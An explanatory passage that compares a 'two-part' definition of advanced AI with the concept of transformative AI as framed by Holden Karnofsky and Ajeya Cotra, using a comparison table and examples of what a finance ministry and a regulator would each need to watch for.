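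### Transformative AI as another marker

A different approach is to define AI by its effect on the world rather than by its abilities. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds research on AI risk, defined transformative AI as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It could be one general machine or many narrow ones, and it wouldn't have to improve itself.

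"Comparable to the industrial revolution" is vague, so Ajeya Cotra used a more precise version in a 2020 forecasting report. Her version requires software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. If growth rose from 3% a year to 30%, for example, the economy would double in under three years instead of about 23.

The concept of transformative AI fits the institutional view better than the two-part definition does, because slow hospitals and cautious regulators delay the transition itself. But Cotra's version partly sets those delays aside by assuming that people use the software wherever it is profitable, so it measures AI's potential effect on the economy more than its actual effect.

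| Question | Two-part definition | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI research continue without human researchers? | Answers this directly | Doesn't answer it, because people could still be doing the research |
| Will work, incomes and political power change on a historic scale? | Doesn't answer it, because the machine might stay inside a laboratory | Answers this directly |
| Could many narrow systems qualify together? | Only if they cover everything humans can do and sustain their own improvement | Yes, if their combined effect is large enough |
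| When can people be sure it has arrived? | After enough generations to rule out levelling off | After the transition is well under way, unless they rely on a forecast |

A finance ministry planning for lost tax revenue should watch for transformative AI. It doesn't need proof that a machine can match people at everything, because revenue from wage taxes could collapse long before that. A regulator worried about losing control of AI research can't rely on economic data, because a laboratory could automate all its research within a few months, before the change showed up in any national statistics. The economy might still be growing at 3% when the regulator most needed to act.
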